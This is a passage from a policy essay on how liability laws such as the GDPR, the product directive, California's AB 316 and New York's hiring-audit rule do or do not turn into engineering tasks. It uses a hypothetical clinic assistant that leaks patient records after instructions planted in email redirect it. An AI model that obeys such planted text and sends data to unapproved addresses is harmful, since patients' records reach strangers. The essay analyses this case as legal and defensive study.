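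In 2022 the Commission proposed another EU law, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims for kinds of harm that the product directive leaves out. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

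The EU law most relevant to the original leak is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The clinic decides why and how to use patients' data, and the integrator handles the data on the clinic's behalf. Both must take security measures suited to the risk, and patients can claim compensation from either one if it breaches its duties. The model provider probably has similar duties when it processes the emails, but the volunteers never handle them.

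The Cyber Resilience Act, which mostly applies from December 2027, comes closer to specifying an engineering task. According to an unofficial copy on Springlex (2024), manufacturers must exercise due diligence over components made by others, including open-source ones. They must also report any weakness they find to whoever maintains the component. If the Act covers the assistant, the integrator would have to check the connector and could not leave that to the volunteers.

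### Blaming the machine in California

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). If the clinic were in California, the model provider, the integrator and the clinic could not defend themselves against a patient's lawsuit by arguing that the AI sent the records on its own. The volunteers' connector may not count as AI under the law's definition, since it only carries out requests.

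The rule removes a version of the scapegoat defence that Cooper and colleagues described, but it gives nobody a new task. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was more at fault. The clinic can therefore still blame the integrator, and the integrator the provider. A narrower Connecticut rule, in force since October, stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

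### The Workday case

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and, according to his complaint, received no offers. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability, and Workday answered that it only sold software.

In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to continue. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has given it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The judge had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool would not know,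 so they would not be discriminating intentionally, and it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

The court also set a limit, under which Workday may be liable for what its own AI does but not for criteria an employer chose. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes the court's comparison with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because it takes no part in the decision.

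The case concerns hiring, so it would not directly help the clinic's patients. But if the clinic used its assistant to reject job applicants, the integrator could be liable, as the clinic's agent, for scores the assistant produced. The clinic would be responsible for any filter it had set up itself. The court has not decided how far such liability might extend to a model provider upstream, and the volunteers have made no hiring decisions.

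Nobody has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. Workday is asking the judge to stop applicants from suing as a group. In its November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers made every decision and that applicants report the same results from 112 employers that enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge has meanwhile let claims under California law go ahead.

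Whatever its outcome, the lawsuit has already shown how the law can keep technical knowledge divided between companies. According to Strydom, the court refused to make Workday hand over applicants' data, because the data belongs to the employers. It also let Workday keep its bias tests of one feature confidential, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer therefore can't assume it will see its vendor's tests. If the integrator tested planted instructions through its lawyers, the clinic might never learn what the integrator's engineers had found.

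### What websites did after the data protection law

These AI laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on engineers, but older laws such as the GDPR offer some evidence. A website is also a composite product, because one page may contain code from dozens of outside vendors that measure traffic, show advertisements or play videos. Under the GDPR, the site's owner may face a large fine for letting these vendors collect visitors' data unlawfully.

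Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the technology vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May 2018, sites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. Dropping a vendor means removing or disabling its code, so the legal duty seems to have reached technical work quickly.

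But by the end of 2018, the drop had disappeared overall and lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. Perhaps sites took the duty seriously only where they expected enforcement. More favourably, they may have removed vendors as a precaution and restored them once the vendors had changed how they handled data. Vendor counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

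Other studies also found an early drop. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found fewer connections to outside vendors even at sites the law did not bind. Vendors may have changed their services for everyone, or site owners may have preferred to maintain one version. Part of the drop may also have been unrelated to the law.

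In *Changes in Third-Party Content on European News Websites after GDPR*, Libert, Graves and Nielsen (2018) found 22% fewer third-party cookies per page on about 200 news sites in July 2018 than in April. They suggested that the GDPR deadline may have prompted publishers to remove code they no longer needed. If so, the law helped by making someone list what was on the page, which may have been nobody's job before.

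Mobile apps changed less. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and After GDPR*, compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law and found little change in how many contained third-party trackers. App developers often get trackers in a ready-made kit that also does something useful, which may make the trackers harder to notice or remove. The clinic's assistant is more like the app in this respect, since the integrator can't simply delete the model or the connector.

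### Employers who decided for themselves

New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer must have an independent auditor compare how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. According to Mills, the maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

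In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only when a tool's score replaces human judgement or carries more weight than any other factor. An employer can decide that it needs no audit because its recruiters have the final say, and it doesn't have to explain that decision to anyone. Some of the employers may not have used such tools. Others may have hidden an audit that showed a large gap between groups, since a rejected applicant could use it in court. The students could also have missed documents that were hard to find, but applicants would have had the same difficulty.

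A state audit in December 2025 suggests that weak enforcement was part of the problem. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints, perhaps because applicants rarely know that software scored them.

This law doesn't require an employer to change the tool, even if the published audit shows bad results. The duty to get the audit falls on the employer, but the vendor's engineers would have to fix the tool. The law may still lead an employer to demand a better product, but with only 18 published audits, there is little sign of this so far.

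### Apps for children

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act makes the makers of apps and websites for children responsible for data that other companies collect through those products, including data collected by ready-made advertising or analytics code. A supplier of such code is generally liable only if it knows that children use the app. The duty therefore clearly falls on the party that chose the code, much as the product directive makes the clinic's integrator responsible for the connector.

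Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children by running them on phones and recording what they sent. They found potential violations in a majority, mainly because of code from outside suppliers. Many suppliers offered a setting that limited tracking of children, but most apps did not use it or failed to pass it on correctly from one supplier to another. In 19% of the apps, information that could identify a user went to suppliers whose terms banned their code from children's apps.

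The suppliers had written a contract term and sometimes built a safeguard, but the data still went out. The study automated its tests, so it identified potential rather than proven violations. It also could not show what the developers knew. Some may have left tracking on because advertising paid for the app.

For *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, Alomar and Egelman (2022) surveyed 127 people who worked on children's apps and interviewed 27. Most relied on app stores to find privacy problems and did not fully understand the outside code they used. They struggled to keep it up to date and choose the right settings. Larger firms paid auditing services to make most of the decisions, while smaller ones tended to assume an app was legal if the store had not rejected it.

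This suggests that ignorance and divided knowledge explain much of the problem, although developers have a reason to present themselves as confused rather than greedy. The threat of a penalty is also limited by what a company can pay. In 2020 the game maker HyperBeard agreed to a $4 million penalty to settle a case about advertising networks in its children's apps, but the Federal Trade Commission accepted $150,000 because the company could not pay the rest.

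### From a statute to an engineer's task

The GDPR requires companies to use security measures suited to the risk. To protect the clinic's patients, someone must turn that duty into a rule in the integrator's code that blocks messages to new addresses. The duty usually passes through several people before it reaches the code, and any of them can fail to pass it on.

A lawyer first decides whether the law applies and what it requires. Some of the New York employers, which could save money by deciding that the law didn't apply to them, probably got this step wrong. A lawyer may also treat the duty only as a matter of drafting documents. Waldman (2018) interviewed engineers and lawyers for *Designing Without Privacy* and found that privacy barely affected the design of many products. If the integrator's lawyer adds a paragraph to the privacy policy but never speaks to the engineers, the assistant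 doesn't change.

Contracts then divide the duty between companies. The clinic's contract may state that the integrator will "maintain appropriate security", which repeats the law without naming a precaution. The integrator is unlikely to get a more specific commitment from a large model provider or from the volunteers.

The clinic's purchasing staff could ask better questions before buying. If they ask "Do you protect against prompt injection?", any firm with a filter can answer yes, even if the filter misses half of all attacks. "Can the assistant send mail to an address that nobody has approved?" would be more useful, but the staff would have to know about the danger already to ask it.

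A manager at the integrator must then turn the promise into a task and give an engineer time for it. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) interviewed six senior engineers at leading technology companies and research institutions, and found that engineers lacked a sense of responsibility and control over privacy and were frustrated by dealing with lawyers. Six people are too few to represent the profession. The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed also paid more attention to privacy than to most other harms.

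The release check, the last step, may confirm only that a security assessment exists, without testing whether the assistant obeys a planted instruction. A product can also pass the check and become unsafe later, when the model provider releases an update.

If each of these five steps independently had an 80% chance of passing the duty on intact, the duty would reach the code intact about 33% of the time (0.8^5). The 80% is only an illustration, but a duty can fail to reach an engineer this way even when everyone involved is fairly competent.

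A distributor that can refuse a product can bypass some of these steps. The children's app developers paid attention to the app stores because a store could refuse their app. The site that distributes the clinic's connector could likewise refuse any mail tool that lets a model write to unapproved addresses. The volunteers would then have a clear reason to add the list of approved addresses, even though none of the laws requires them to. But developers may treat acceptance by the distributor as proof that they have met the law, as the smaller app makers did, and the distributor may miss problems or favour its own products.

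### More paperwork and larger suppliers

Critics of liability argue that firms respond with documents instead of safer products, and there is some evidence for this. For *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2019) monitored 6,579 popular websites across the EU. By the time the GDPR took effect, 62.1% displayed cookie notices, 16 percentage points more than in January 2018, but many of the notices did not give visitors a working choice. A site could add a notice on its own, but the more useful change, letting visitors refuse third-party cookies, also required the third parties to cooperate.

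However, sites also responded by removing vendors. The objection is more persuasive against duties that a firm can meet with a document, such as publishing an audit, than against a duty to stop a particular behaviour, which an inspector can test directly. For example, an inspector can send the clinic's assistant a planted instruction and check whether it sends a message out.

Critics also argue that liability favours large companies. Johnson and colleagues found that websites were more likely to drop small vendors, which increased a standard measure of market concentration by 17%, and that Facebook and Google gained relative share. Like the drop in vendors, the increase in concentration had faded overall by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising. Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost less than its competitors. A website owner who is responsible for vendors may feel safer with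 a well-known one, whether or not it handles data more carefully.

The integrator could reason the same way. Under the product directive, it pays for faults in the volunteers' connector and can't recover the money from them, so it might replace the connector with one sold by the model provider. This would leave one fewer boundary where responsibility could get lost and give the patient a richer company to sue, but it would also make the integrator even more dependent on the provider.

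Suppliers may also withdraw to avoid being sued. In the early 1990s, American patients sued large chemical companies that had supplied the plastics in failed medical implants, after some of the implants' makers went bankrupt. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They found that implant patents fell sharply after the suppliers' risk of being sued rose, but the suppliers' own patents for plastics showed no significant drop. The increased risk apparently did more harm to those who depended on the suppliers than to the suppliers themselves.

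A model provider facing similar lawsuits might refuse to serve clinics. However, patents measure invention, not safety, and some of the implants that were never developed might have been harmful. Model providers also earn far more from their customers than the chemical companies earned from the small amounts of plastic in implants, so they have more reason to stay in the market.

### Dividing duties by four tests

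Under the AI Act's fixed roles, most of the duties can fall on whoever changed a product's purpose, even if they know little about the product. Joint liability ensures that patients can collect compensation, but it does not define what each engineer should do.

An alternative is the proposal in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* to divide responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Its case rests on the idea that a party should have both knowledge and control before the law holds it responsible, and that no single party in an AI supply chain has enough of both. Applied to the clinic's leak, the four tests give roughly the following:

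| Party | Contribution | Knowledge | Control | Ability to prevent the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A model that obeys planted text | How often it does so, but not how the clinic uses it | Training and updates | Can make the attack rarer |
| Volunteers | A connector that can write to anyone | Little about any one product | The connector's defaults | Can build the approved list |
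| Integrator | No approval step | How the parts fit together | The application | Can require a click |
| Clinic | Test results within reach | What the folders contain | The settings | Can close the folders, once it knows of the danger |

The integrator does well on all four tests, so it would have the main duty. The provider would owe the integrator test results, and the clinic would owe it information about the folders. This is more sensible than giving the whole duty to the provider or the clinic.

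But the proposal would keep primary responsibility with the regulated user, here the clinic, which has less technical knowledge than the integrator. The proposal mainly concerns organisations such as banks and online platforms, which may have specialists who can question a supplier. For a small clinic, the proposal's four tests and its default answer would assign responsibility to different parties.

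A judge can also apply the tests after a leak more easily than an engineer can apply them before one. All four parties could again conclude that someone else had more control. To avoid this, a regulator could apply the tests in advance to a common type of product and publish the result as a specific duty. For assistants that send email, the duty might require the firm selling the application to block messages to any address that a person has not approved. The integrator's engineer could build and test that without asking a lawyer what "appropriate" means.
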